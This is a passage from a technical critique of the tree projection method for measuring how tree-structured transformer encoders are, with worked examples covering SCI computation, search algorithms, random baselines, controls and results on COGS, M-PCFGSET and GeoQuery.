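Fits to supplied trees have a similar weakness when h is unrestricted, as Andreas, a co-author of the tree projection paper, had pointed out. SCI is less affected because it involves no fitting, and a transformer whose representations of phrases change with context will have a high SCI however powerful h is. But a low SCI shows only that some h exists, not that it is simple.

Semanticists face the same difficulty, since any semantics can be recast as compositional. Zadrozny (1995), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proves a version of this result and proposes restricting the meaning function to a limited class, which restores the distinction between compositional and non-compositional semantics.

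An unrestricted h can hide a lot of non-compositional computation, even in networks built as trees. In *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, Dankers and Titov (2023) trained tree-structured networks to evaluate bracketed sums and differences, but changed the meaning of 0 in 12% of the training expressions. In the right-hand part of these expressions, 0 stood for the leftmost number of the whole expression. That number isn't available to the right-hand part until the two halves meet at the root, so the network has to carry a record of the unresolved zeros up the tree instead of computing a value at each node. The networks still came close to the right answers. When Dankers and Titov limited the information that could pass from node to node, errors rose disproportionately on the altered expressions.

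The architecture of these networks guaranteed the context-invariance that SCI measures, yet they postponed much of the interpretation to the root. A transformer could similarly have phrase vectors that only record the words and leave the interpretation to a later component, and SCI alone wouldn't detect this.

One response is to count the complexity of the composition rule as part of the measurement. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, do this with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They describe each of a model's vectors by a short sequence of symbols, and define the compositionality of the whole set of vectors Z as

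C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W),

where W is the set of symbol sequences that allows the shortest overall description. The denominator is the length of the rule that turns symbols into vectors, plus whatever is needed to correct its errors. The score is high when the vectors are varied but a short rule generates them. A lookup table is a long rule. With a vocabulary of 100 words and sentences of five words, a table with an entry for every sentence has ten billion entries, while a rule that concatenates word embeddings needs only 100 embeddings and a few lines of code. On artificial data, where Elmoznino and colleagues knew the rule that had generated the vectors, the score fell as the table's entries covered longer chunks of words.

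Researchers can only estimate C(Z) in practice, because finding the shortest description requires an exponentially large search. C(Z) also doesn't show whether the best rule follows a binary tree over the words, whereas tree projections do.

In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) have since proposed another definition based on compression. They object to methods, including Andreas's, that rely on parts or composition rules chosen in advance. For an object x made of parts a and b, they measure the extra information needed to describe the best compressed model of x, given the best models of a and b separately. For instance, a block of code shared by two programs may be worth turning into a function only once the programs are joined. But the definition applies to objects such as strings and images, and the researcher still chooses how to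 divide them, so it doesn't recover a tree from a transformer's computation.

A more direct way to address the lookup-table problem would be to train a tree-structured network with a small h on the trees that SCI selects for some of the sentences, then measure its error on phrases it has not seen. A low error would be evidence of a reusable rule, which a low SCI is not. This test would require the training that tree projections were designed to avoid, but only for one set of trees.

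## Computing the tree score step by step

To score a trained transformer, Murty and colleagues need only the model and a set of sentences. They measure the SCI of every span in a sentence, find a tree whose constituents have low SCI, compare that tree with random ones, and average the difference over the sentences. Their models had an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. The procedure examines only the encoder, so they limited the decoder to two layers, which leaves most of the sentence processing to the encoder.

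### From a sentence to a chart of distances

The first step is an ordinary run of the encoder on the whole sentence. A span's contextual vector is the sum of the final-layer vectors of its words, so one run is enough for all the spans.

Computing the context-free vectors takes a separate run for each span, using what Murty and colleagues call a T-shaped attention mask. The mask allows attention across the whole sentence up to the threshold layer, and only within the span in later layers. The name presumably refers to the wide bar and narrow stem this pattern forms.

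To turn relevance scores into attention weights, a layer exponentiates them and divides by their total. The mask leaves the outside words out of that total. If sᵢⱼ is the relevance of word j to word i, the masked weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), with k running over the words in the span.

Suppose *apples* normally puts 40% of its attention on *red*, 20% on itself and 40% on *are delicious*. In the first masked layer of the run for *red apples*, it puts 67% on *red* and 33% on itself. So the mask removes what the outside words contributed and also increases the weight on the words inside. This increase can change a vector even when the outside words carried no useful information, and SCI counts the change as dependence on context.

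Next, we pool the masked vectors over the span and take the cosine distance between the pooled vector and the contextual vector. The results fill a chart with one cell per span. The chart below, for *red apples are delicious*, uses the same invented phrase values as before, except that *apples are delicious* is now 0.35. Rows give the first word of the span and columns give the last.

| | red | apples | are | delicious |
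|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **apples** | | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| **are** | | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **delicious** | | | | 0.10 |

Pooling can cancel out changes to individual word vectors. Suppose the contextual vectors of *red* and *apples* are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both become (1, 0) when the rest of the sentence is hidden. Each vector moves by a cosine distance of 0.29, but the sum is (2, 0) in both runs, so the phrase has an SCI of zero. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the vectors are used afterwards. The change would affect a decoder that attends to the words one by one.

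A drawback of cosine distance is that its scale differs between models. If all of a model's vectors point in similar directions, its SCI values will all be small, and so will its tree score. Euclidean distance would also depend on the vectors' lengths, so the choice between summing and averaging when pooling would matter, because sums grow with the number of words.

The masked runs take most of the computation. A sentence of n words needs n(n + 1)/2 runs, including the ordinary one, which is 55 for ten words and 210 for twenty. The layers up to the threshold give the same vectors every time, so they need to run only once. Above the threshold, a masked run has to process only the words in its span. For twenty words, this reduces the total from 4,200 word positions per layer to 1,540, which is still 77 times as many as in an ordinary run. The runs are also independent, so a GPU can process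 many at once. Even so, scoring 3,000 ten-word sentences takes 165,000 short runs, and a model trained on Kim and Linzen's data had 100 saved checkpoints to score.

### Choosing the threshold layer

Murty and colleagues describe their method as completely unsupervised, but they tuned the threshold layer on parse match, choosing the one whose trees agreed best with the reference trees. Neither the SCI computation nor the tree search uses the reference trees, but the choice of threshold layer does, and it determines which SCI is computed.

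Tuning the threshold can't have leaked much information. A six-layer encoder has only six thresholds that block anything, so choosing one conveys at most 2.6 bits, far too few to specify trees for thousands of sentences. The recovered trees therefore do come from the transformer. But the best of six noisy results tends to be better than a typical one, so the reported parse match is probably somewhat too high. The size of the error depends on how much the results vary between thresholds and on whether the tuning used the same sentences as the final measurement.

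The threshold also affects the tree score. A higher threshold leaves fewer layers in which the masked and ordinary runs can diverge, so SCI values generally shrink. If tuning selects threshold 1 for one model and threshold 3 for another, a difference between their tree scores may come from the thresholds rather than the models.

Researchers cannot tune the threshold on parse match without reference trees. In that case, the natural default is zero, the only threshold that Theorem 1 covers. When reference trees exist, researchers would do better to tune the threshold on one set of sentences, measure on another, and report the results at every threshold.

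### Choosing the splits

The paper's Algorithm 1 builds the tree from the top down. At each step it considers every way to split a span in two, adds the SCI of the two parts, and keeps the split with the lowest sum. In the chart above, the whole sentence has three possible splits:

- *red* | *apples are delicious*: 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45
- *red apples* | *are delicious*: 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15
- *red apples are* | *delicious*: 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40

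The middle split is the best. Each of its parts has two words and can split in only one way, so the resulting tree is ((red apples) (are delicious)), with a total of 0.15 for its two phrases. This is also the best of the five trees.

The greedy search chooses each split without accounting for the splits that must follow, and it never revises a choice. For example, the phrase values could instead be 0.20 for *red apples*, 0.40 for *apples are*, 0.05 for *are delicious*, 0.10 for *red apples are* and 0.50 for *apples are delicious*. Splitting off *delicious* now gives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, while splitting in the middle gives 0.25, so the algorithm splits off *delicious*. The best way to divide *red apples are* is then to keep *red apples* together, which adds another 0.20. The phrases in the resulting tree, (((red apples) are) delicious), total 0.30, compared with 0.25 for ((red apples) (are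 delicious)).

The SCIs of single words contributed to this mistake because they affect the greedy choice, even though they can't affect which tree is best. If each word had an SCI of 0.20 instead of 0.10, splitting off *delicious* would have scored 0.30, and the algorithm would have found the best tree.

Dynamic programming avoids the problem by working from short spans to long ones. Let best(i, j) be the lowest total for any tree over words i to j. Then best(i, i) = SCI(i, i), and for longer spans

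best(i, j) = SCI(i, j) + min over k of [best(i, k) + best(k + 1, j)].

In the second example, with single words left out, `best` is 0.20 for *red apples*, 0.05 for *are delicious* and 0.30 for *red apples are*. For the whole sentence, splitting in the middle gives a total of 0.25, and splitting off *delicious* gives 0.30. The search picks the lower total, which gives the correct tree.

For a twenty-word sentence, the exact search compares 1,330 combinations of span and split, and the greedy search compares at most 190. Both take little computation next to 210 runs of a neural network, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the greedy search. Murty and colleagues took the greedy procedure from *A Minimal Span-Based Neural Constituency Parser* (Stern, Andreas and Klein, 2017), where both kinds of search gave competitive results. But Stern and colleagues had trained their span scores to produce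 correct parses, whereas transformers aren't trained to have SCI values that suit a greedy search.

One argument for greedy search is that exact search may favour trees with long spans. Longer spans leave fewer words outside to hide, so they probably tend to have lower SCI whatever the model's structure. Suppose SCI is 0.05 for each hidden word in an eight-word sentence. A tree that peels off one word at a time has phrases of seven, six, five, four, three and two words, with a total SCI of 1.05. A balanced tree, with two four-word phrases and four two-word phrases, has a total of 1.60. Exact search therefore picks the peeling tree, even though SCI here depends only on span length. Trees that peel words off the left also resemble much of English syntax, so this bias could inflate parse match. Greedy search doesn't have this bias in the example, because every way to split a given span hides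 the same number of words in total.

It would make sense to run both searches and report how often they disagree. Theorem 1's bound also applies to the greedy trees, but it may be looser for them.

### Subtracting the random baseline

The SCI of the recovered tree can't serve as the score by itself. Consider an encoder that ignores context completely and gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Every span has an SCI of zero, so every tree fits perfectly, and the model would look as tree-like as possible. (The paper describes such encoders as having "high SCI scores for all trees", which is the wrong way round under its own definition of SCI as a distance.)

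Murty and colleagues therefore subtract the recovered tree's SCI from the average SCI of random trees. For a dataset D, the tree score is

(1/|D|) Σ_S [ E_T SCI(S, T) − SCI(S, T̂(S)) ],

where T̂(S) is the recovered tree and E_T is the average over all binary trees for the sentence, each counted equally. The context-free encoder now scores zero.

In the first chart, the phrases in the five trees add up to 0.15, 0.35, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.45, for an average of 0.48. The tree score is this average minus the lowest total, or 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33. Single words add 0.40 to every tree, so they don't affect the score.

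For longer sentences, there is no need to list or sample the trees. Let N(m) be the number of binary trees over m words. A span of m words in an n-word sentence is a constituent of a random tree with probability

N(m) × N(n − m + 1) / N(n),

because there are N(m) ways to arrange the words inside the span, and N(n − m + 1) ways to arrange the rest of the sentence with the span treated as one word. Multiplying each cell of the chart by this probability and adding up gives the exact average. For a phrase of two or three words out of four, the probability is 2/5, and the five phrase values in the chart sum to 1.20, so the average is again 0.48.

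Because the baseline is subtracted, the tree score measures how much better the recovered tree fits than a random tree does on average. Suppose one model's recovered trees have an SCI of 0.05 against a random average of 0.30, while another's have an SCI of 0.80 against 1.20. The second model has the higher tree score, 0.40 to 0.25, although a tree describes it much less well. Theorem 1 bounds the error using only the recovered tree's SCI, so papers should report that SCI alongside the tree score.

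The score also grows with sentence length, other things being equal, because a twenty-word tree has 18 phrases besides the whole sentence and a four-word tree has two. This makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. Dividing the score by the number of phrases would help. Dividing it by the random average would also help, and would express the score of 0.33 as a 69% reduction from that average.

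### Algorithm 1 computes a different score

Algorithm 1 returns a score along with the tree. At each node of the recovered tree, it picks one random split of that node's span, subtracts the cost of the chosen split from the cost of the random one, and adds up these differences. It never follows the random split further down. Murty and colleagues describe the score as using a sampling estimate of the random average in the formula, but it estimates a different quantity.

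In the first chart, the three possible splits of the whole sentence have values of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, so a random split averages 0.333. The chosen split has a value of 0.15, which is 0.183 lower. The two-word phrases add nothing to the score because each can be split only one way. The expected score is therefore about 0.18, a little over half of what the formula gives.

Much of the gap comes from *apples are*, the most context-dependent phrase in the chart. A random tree can produce it by splitting *red apples are* or *apples are delicious*. Neither of those phrases is in the recovered tree, so Algorithm 1 never splits them, and the 0.40 for *apples are* never enters its baseline.

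Continuing the random splits until every word is separate would produce complete random trees, but the results still wouldn't match the formula. If each split is equally likely, ((red apples) (are delicious)) comes up a third of the time rather than a fifth, because it is the only tree with a middle split at the top.

| Random baseline | Expected tree score in the example |
|---|---|
| Complete trees, all equally likely (the published formula) | 0.33 |
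| Complete trees, built by random splits | 0.275 |
| One random split at each node of the recovered tree (Algorithm 1) | 0.18 |

The two scores differ by more than scale because the single words' SCIs cancel in the formula but not in Algorithm 1, where a random split can cut off a word when the chosen split doesn't. If every word's SCI rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the expected score under Algorithm 1 would rise from 0.18 to 0.32, while the formula would still give 0.33. A model could therefore appear more tree-like under Algorithm 1 only because its word vectors depended more on context.

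The algorithm can also score a worse tree higher than a better one. In the example where greedy search fails, the tree it returns has an expected score of 0.25. The better tree would have scored 0.10, partly because a balanced tree over four words has only one node with more than one possible split. The formula ranks the two trees correctly, giving 0.20 to the greedy tree and 0.25 to the better one.

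Sampling adds some noise too. On the first chart, a single run of Algorithm 1 returns 0, 0.25 or 0.30 with equal probability. This noise matters little over a large dataset, since the standard error would be about 0.002 with 3,000 sentences like this one.

Murty's *Tree Projections* comes with code, including a script that computes a model's trees and score from a saved checkpoint. According to the documentation, which doesn't specify the random baseline, the score should rise as a model trains. The example command for a four-layer encoder sets the depth to six, so anyone reproducing the results should check the settings. The chart above can be used to test this or any other implementation. An output of 0.33 indicates the published formula, while outputs that vary between 0, 0.25 and 0.30 indicate Algorithm 1.

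### Adapting the procedure to left-to-right models

Computing the context-free vectors takes far fewer runs in left-to-right models, which include most large language models. Later words can't affect earlier ones in these models, so a single run that hides everything before *apples* gives the context-free vectors for *apples*, *apples are* and *apples are delicious*. A twenty-word sentence then needs 20 runs, one per starting word, instead of 210.

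But the same property makes exact search uninformative. A span at the start of the sentence has no earlier words to hide, so its SCI is always zero. The tree (((red apples) are) delicious) contains only such spans, so its total SCI is zero. The same is true of the corresponding left-branching tree for any sentence and any left-to-right model. No tree can have a lower total, so exact search will always return this one unless another tree ties with it.

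The tree score then no longer measures how tree-structured the computation is. Because the recovered tree's phrases have an SCI of zero, the score is just the average SCI of the phrases in random trees, which rises whenever the model uses earlier words more.

Greedy search doesn't fail as badly, because it compares one split at a time. At the top of the tree, the left part always has an SCI of zero, so the algorithm chooses the right part that depends least on the words before it. This criterion is reasonable and doesn't fix the answer in advance. However, the search works only because it fails to find the minimum, which is a questionable basis for a measurement.

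In *BabyLM Challenge*, a Stanford student project, Little and Ravoson added the masks to GPT-2, a left-to-right model, and found that the tree score rose as they trained it on about 10 million words. They don't discuss spans at the start of a sentence, and some of that rise could reflect greater use of context. They also tried to compute a similar score during training, but this was so slow that they cut every sentence to ten words. They attribute the slowness to a recursive search whose running time grows with the cube of the sentence length.

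A partial remedy is to put other text before each sentence, so that there is earlier text to hide even for spans at the start. The first token may need special treatment, because many trained language models direct a lot of attention to it whatever it is, and hiding it can disturb every vector in the span. These changes wouldn't test whether a phrase is independent of the words after it, because the model's design guarantees that independence for every span.

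Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, replace SCI with a score designed for left-to-right models. They use the hidden state hⱼ at word j, taken from a few attention heads in one layer, as a summary of the sentence up to that word. For a span from word i to word j, their score is

‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖,

where orth(x, y) = x − (x · y)y is the part of x perpendicular to y. For vectors of length one, each term is the sine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are parallel. The first term compares the state at the end of the span with the state just before the span begins. The second compares the state at the next word with the state at the end of the span. A term is zero if the sentence has no word in the required position. High values indicate independence, so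 the greedy search now looks for the split with the highest sum.

This score requires no masked runs, since the ordinary run provides every hidden state, and the computation needed to score all the spans grows only with the square of the sentence length. It also takes the following word into account, which SCI can't do in a left-to-right model. But perpendicular vectors aren't necessarily independent. If the model computed hⱼ by rotating hᵢ₋₁ through 90 degrees, the context would completely determine the span's state, yet the first term would still be at its maximum. Nandi and colleagues developed the score mainly as a training objective, to push chosen heads towards given trees. In a model without that training, a high score is weaker evidence of tree structure than a low SCI, because it doesn't test what changes when the context is hidden.

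## Checking that the recovered tree describes the model

The search returns a tree for any chart of numbers, even random ones. The recovered tree is evidence about the model only if it fits better than other trees would and the difference can't be explained by chance, sentence length or the model's scale of distances.

### Trivial trees

A right-branching tree splits off the first word, then the next, and so on, as in (red (apples (are delicious))). Anyone can draw it without looking at a model. Murty and colleagues compare such trees, and their left-branching mirror images, with the trees they recovered. The table gives bracketing F1 against the reference trees:

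| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the transformer | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Always right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Always left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The recovered trees score 0.4 points higher than right-branching ones on COGS, but 11.6 and 21.7 points lower on the other two datasets. These results slightly favor the transformer, because Murty and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best F1 on the training sentences and also tuned the threshold layer on F1. The table has no margins of error, so the 0.4-point difference may be noise. The GeoQuery figures come from only 109 held-out questions.

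A method can lose to right-branching trees and still partly succeed. This baseline, which *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) calls *RBRANCH*, encodes the significant fact that English tends to branch right, and the method starts without that fact. On M-PCFGSET, the recovered trees score nearly 20 points better than random ones, so they contain information about how the operations nest.

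The model's own tree may also differ from the reference tree, even on M-PCFGSET, where the reference comes from the order of operations rather than a theory of syntax. To compute *reverse shift A B*, a model could shift the list and then reverse the result, which gives the tree (reverse (shift (A B))). It could also merge the two operations into one and apply the merged operation to the list, which gives ((reverse shift) (A B)). Both methods are compositional and give the right answer, but the second tree has an F1 of only 2/3 against the first.

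One way to look for structure without a reference is to compare the trees from several training runs. *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers* (2018) did this for networks that learn to choose their own trees. On two datasets, trees from different runs had an average F1 of 42.6 and 55.0 against each other, compared with 32.6 and 35.9 for random trees. Yet they matched a standard parser's trees no better than random ones did. The networks had learned something consistent that wasn't ordinary syntax. (Agreement can also come from a shared bias towards one shape of tree, so this check doesn't replace the others.)

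The COGS result is weak evidence in the other direction. The recovered trees have an F1 of 75.6, but right-branching trees, which ignore the transformer, score about as well, so the score doesn't show that the recovered trees reflect the transformer's computation. If the reference trees are binary, the recovered and right-branching trees could share anywhere from about half to nearly all of their constituents. Computing F1 between these two sets of trees would measure the overlap directly.

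Recall for each type of phrase also helps distinguish the recovered trees from simple right-branching ones. In *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, Li and Lu (2023) extracted trees from BERT by measuring how much its vectors change when the sentence around a span changes. On the Penn Treebank, these trees had an F1 of 49.0, against 39.8 for right-branching trees. BERT's trees contained 65% of the noun phrases and 39% of the verb phrases, while the right-branching trees contained 25% and 72%, so BERT's trees clearly weren't right-branching trees with a few corrections.

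The table should also include balanced trees, which split each span near the middle. *FastTrees* (2021) reports an F1 of 24.5 for them on newswire text, against 18.6 for random trees. A search could favour balanced trees just because of how SCI varies with span length, and would then look better than chance.

The search algorithm can introduce its own bias. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) showed that a widely used algorithm could produce only some of the possible trees and favoured right-branching ones, which inflated results on English. Murty and colleagues' greedy search treats left and right alike unless two splits tie. If the code keeps the first of several tied splits, a model with the same SCI for every span would get a right-branching tree every time, because each split would separate the first word from the rest. Its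 F1 on COGS would be 75.2.

The most direct comparison uses SCI and needs no reference trees. In the chart from the previous section, the recovered tree for *red apples are delicious* has a total of 0.15, while the left-branching tree has 0.35 and the right-branching tree 0.45. If the right-branching tree's total were nearly as low as the recovered tree's on most sentences, there would be little reason to prefer the recovered tree, which is a more complicated description. Murty and colleagues compare the recovered tree's SCI only with the average over random trees.

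### Scores of zero, and scores from chance

An encoder that ignores context has a tree score of zero, even though every tree fits it perfectly. An encoder in which every span depends heavily and equally on its context also scores zero, but its SCI provides no evidence that any tree fits. Only the raw SCI distinguishes these two cases.

A positive score can also come from chance, because the search picks the tree with the lowest total SCI among many. If a separate coin flip sets the SCI of each phrase in a four-word sentence to 0.10 or 0.30, the average tree has an expected total of 0.40, but the best of the five trees has an expected total of 0.275. The expected tree score is therefore 0.125, even though the SCI values are random.

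This effect grows with length, since longer sentences have more trees to choose from. A three-word sentence's tree has one phrase besides the whole sentence, and the same coin flips give 0.05 for it. A four-word sentence's tree has two such phrases, and the coin flips give 0.0625 for each. Dividing the score by the number of phrases therefore doesn't fully correct for length.

To estimate how much of a score comes from this selection, we can shuffle the values in the chart among spans of the same length and search again. For *red apples are delicious*, the real chart scores 0.33 and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.19, so exact search finds more than half of the real score, on average, when the same values are arranged at random. A third of the shuffles also score 0.33, so one sentence is not enough evidence, but real scores consistently above the shuffled average over thousands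 of sentences would be informative. The control requires no further runs of the transformer. It is imperfect because overlapping spans tend to have similar SCI values for reasons unrelated to trees, and shuffling removes that similarity too.

The shuffle should stay within each span length because longer spans probably have lower SCI whatever the model's structure. Li and Lu found this pattern in their own measurements on BERT and rescaled the values separately for each length before searching. The same rescaling would work for SCI, although Theorem 1 would no longer apply directly to the rescaled totals.

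### Comparing two models

Long sentences dominate the average tree score, so length affects the comparison even when two models are scored on the same sentences. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset have four words and half have twenty. For model X, the recovered tree's advantage over random trees is 0.05 per phrase at both lengths. For model Y, it is 0.10 on short sentences and 0.04 on long ones. Model X has the higher tree score, 0.50 to 0.46, but model Y has the higher per-phrase advantage when averaged over sentences, 0.07 to 0.05.

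The overall size of the distances matters even more. Suppose every span vector is the sum of a part c that all spans share and a part of length one that varies, at right angles to c. If the varying parts of two vectors are at cosine distance D, the full vectors are at distance

D / (1 + |c|²).

When c has length 3, the distances and the tree score are all a tenth of what they would be without c, but the recovered trees are the same. Two models could therefore process phrases identically and still have tree scores that differ tenfold, and a model's score could rise during training only because c shrank. This is a concern for Murty and colleagues' 2023 paper, which compares the tree scores of transformers with different numbers of layers.

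The ratio of the recovered trees' SCI to the random average avoids this problem, because it stays the same when all distances shrink by the same factor. The raw SCI does change, so papers that report it beside the tree score should also give a reference distance, such as the typical distance between the vectors of unrelated spans. Murty and colleagues measured a distance of this kind as a control when they tested Assumption 1.

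Another option is to remove the shared part before measuring. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the mean from each dimension of the vectors and divides by its standard deviation. It also divides Euclidean distances by a factor that accounts for sentence length and vector size, so a value near √2 means the vectors changed about as much as if they had been redrawn at random.

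### Adding noise to words

Murty and colleagues tested the recovered trees by adding a little Gaussian noise to one word's initial vector and measuring how far another word's final vector moved. They did this on 500 inputs sampled from each dataset. The noisy word was either inside the second word's constituent or outside it, at the same distance from the second word. In *red apples are*, where *red apples* is a constituent, the inside word for *apples* is *red* and the outside word is *are*.

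In six of the eight encoders, noise inside the constituent had a significantly larger effect than noise outside it (p < 10⁻⁴). When the constituents came from random trees, noise inside and outside them had similar effects.

This evidence isn't fully independent of the trees. The search chose constituents that change little when the outside words disappear, so we should expect noise in those words to have little effect too. But the test still adds evidence, because blocking attention puts the transformer in a situation that didn't occur in training, while slight noise leaves attention working as usual. If low SCI values came only from chance or from side effects of blocking, the recovered trees should do no better than random ones. The result makes that explanation unlikely for six encoders, but it remains possible for the other two.

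The equal-distance rule has a less obvious weakness. Only two words lie at a given distance from *apples*, one on each side, so the test always compares a word on the left with a word on the right. Suppose an encoder ignores phrases and makes each word's vector depend on all the later words and none of the earlier ones. This is the mirror image of a left-to-right model, so exact search would pick the right-branching tree, and the tree score would be positive. The encoder would also pass the noise test, because every constituent of a right-branching tree runs to the end of the sentence, so the inside word is always the one on the right. Random trees favor neither side, so the random-tree control would show no difference.

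Greedy search wouldn't necessarily choose right-branching trees for this encoder. Still, a mild preference for later words, combined with trees that mostly branch right, would bias the test in the same direction. Repeating the test with right-branching trees would expose the problem, because those trees would do as well as the recovered ones. Researchers could also compare only words on the same side, such as by measuring the next word's effect when it belongs to the same phrase and when it doesn't.

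A more independent test would measure something that SCI ignores, such as how a constituent affects the words around it. Li and Lu replaced a span with a single mask token, which stands for an unknown word, and measured the change in the surrounding words' vectors. They also moved the span to the start or end of the sentence. Their third alteration, masking everything outside the span, is close to SCI. BERT's F1 of 49.0 came from using all three alterations. It fell to 47.2 without replacement, 44.2 without masking the context and 40.9 without movement, so the alterations provide partly different information about syntax.

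Alleman and colleagues swapped pairs of spans in Treebank sentences. BERT's vectors changed less when both spans were phrases than when they were non-phrases of the same lengths. Swapping two neighbouring words changed the vectors more if the words belonged to different phrases, even after the researchers accounted for how often the two words occur together. The trees came from linguists, so this result isn't circular. Running the same swaps on trees that SCI selected would test whether those trees predict effects that SCI didn't use to select them.

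### Untrained models and shuffled sentences

Some methods find apparent structure in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks gave plausible results on networks with random weights. It recommends repeating every analysis on such a network and comparing the results.

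An untrained encoder is a good control for tree scores because its attention already mixes context into each word's representation. SCI therefore varies from span to span, and the search will find some tree that beats the average. If the untrained encoder's score is close to the trained one's, relative to the size of its distances, the architecture and the search explain most of the result.

This control can use a fully random model or one that keeps the trained word embeddings and randomizes only the layers above them. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested both by training classifiers to predict grammatical features from the models' vectors. The classifiers did better than always guessing the most frequent answer, apparently because the vectors still identified the words, but much worse than classifiers given vectors from trained models. For tree scores, keeping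 the trained embeddings would isolate what the layers had learned.

No published study seems to have computed tree scores for untrained or shuffled controls, and neither of Murty and colleagues' papers reports any. Their finding that scores usually rise during training is a partial substitute, since the architecture stays the same, but a change in the scale of the distances could also raise the scores. Alleman and colleagues ran their swaps on untrained models and found that the resulting changes were constant across layers and types of swap. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) found that attention could extract most of the information about a sentence's syntax tree from trained transformers but not from random ones. Both results are encouraging, but neither study measured SCI.

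Shuffling the words of each test sentence checks whether the score depends on word order. A model that follows phrases should lose most of its advantage over random trees on a shuffled sentence such as *delicious red are apples*. If it doesn't, the score probably reflects the individual words or the sentence length. Unfamiliar input may also increase all the distances, so the ratio of the score to the random average is again safer than the raw score.

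A stricter control is to train a second model on shuffled text. Alleman and colleagues suggest this for their own method, because models trained that way still do well on some tests of syntactic knowledge. If such a model had the same tree score as one trained on normal text, the score would have little to do with phrase structure.

Researchers can also change a sentence's words while keeping its structure. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested syntax classifiers on sentences with nonsense words, as in *Jabberwocky*, because a classifier that extracts syntax should do equally well on them. A milder version of this test is easy to run on COGS, because its sentences were generated by a grammar. Replacing *hedgehog* with another noun from the training data should leave the recovered tree unchanged. If the tree often changes, it depends more on the words than on the sentence's structure.

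## Following tree-likeness through training

Researchers usually save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Computing the tree score for each checkpoint gives a curve that shows whether and when a transformer becomes more tree-like. The architecture and test sentences stay the same, which removes two of the difficulties in comparing different models. The threshold layer should also stay the same, since it affects the tree score, but Murty and colleagues don't say whether they used the same one for all of a model's checkpoints.

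Small changes in such a curve may mean nothing. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) compared trees from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in language models with a built-in component that produces them. The trees stayed similar but never stopped changing, possibly because training examples arrive in random order. A rise in parse match, the F1 between recovered and reference trees, is only interesting if it exceeds this kind of fluctuation.

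### Three datasets and eight encoders

Murty and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks that turn one sequence into another. COGS, Kim and Linzen's dataset, pairs sentences with logical forms. For *A cookie was blessed*, the output is

cookie(x₁) AND bless.theme(x₃, x₁).

The subscripts are word positions, counted from zero, and "theme" marks the thing that the action affects.

M-PCFGSET consists of nested operations on lists, such as *copy interleave_second reverse shift H13 C19 H9 O20*. The innermost operation, *shift*, turns the list H13 C19 into C19 H13, and *reverse* restores the original order. *interleave_second* merges the result with the list H9 O20, starting with the second list, which gives H9 H13 O20 C19, and *copy* leaves this unchanged. Murty and colleagues removed the original dataset's commas between lists, so that the model has to work out where each list ends, and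 gave every list two elements so that only one reading is possible. They also replaced the operations that discard a list with interleaving, because the meaning of a sentence rarely leaves out the meaning of a whole phrase.

In GeoQuery, the question *What is the population density of Wyoming?* becomes a query for the value A such that some B has density A and B is Wyoming.

| | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
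|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 24,115 | 65,734 | 434 |
| In-domain validation examples | 3,000 | 16,434 | 109 |
| Test examples with new combinations | 21,000 | 10,175 | 334 |
| Layers in the encoder | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 |
| Training updates | 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Updates between checkpoints | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

Every model had a two-layer decoder, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of length 512. Murty and colleagues left out the six-layer encoder on GeoQuery because it quickly overfit the few training questions.

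### How the scores changed

The tree score rose during training in every encoder except the four-layer one on GeoQuery, or seven of the eight. Parse match rose for all six encoders on COGS and M-PCFGSET, but Murty and colleagues report no such trend on GeoQuery.

The rise in parse match is the stronger evidence that the encoders' computation changed, because a change in the overall size of the distances can raise the tree score but not the parse match.

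Even so, the recovered trees may have improved only by becoming more right-branching. Right-branching trees already match the reference trees fairly well, so becoming more like them would raise parse match even if the model had learned nothing about particular phrases. Plotting the F1 between recovered and right-branching trees at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise this explains.

GeoQuery is too small to support a strong conclusion. It has 434 training questions, so 50,000 updates would make about 115 passes through the data even if each update used only one question. Only one of the two encoders became more tree-like, and Murty and colleagues don't explain why the other didn't.

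### A supervised probe levels off early

For comparison, Murty and colleagues trained a probe, a one-layer transformer decoder, to write out a sentence's reference tree from the encoder's output vectors. They applied it to checkpoints of the four-layer encoders on COGS and M-PCFGSET. The probe's F1 on test sentences rose at first, then stayed about the same after 4,000 updates on COGS and 50,000 on M-PCFGSET, while parse match kept rising. They conclude that supervised probing can't discover latent trees as effectively as their method.

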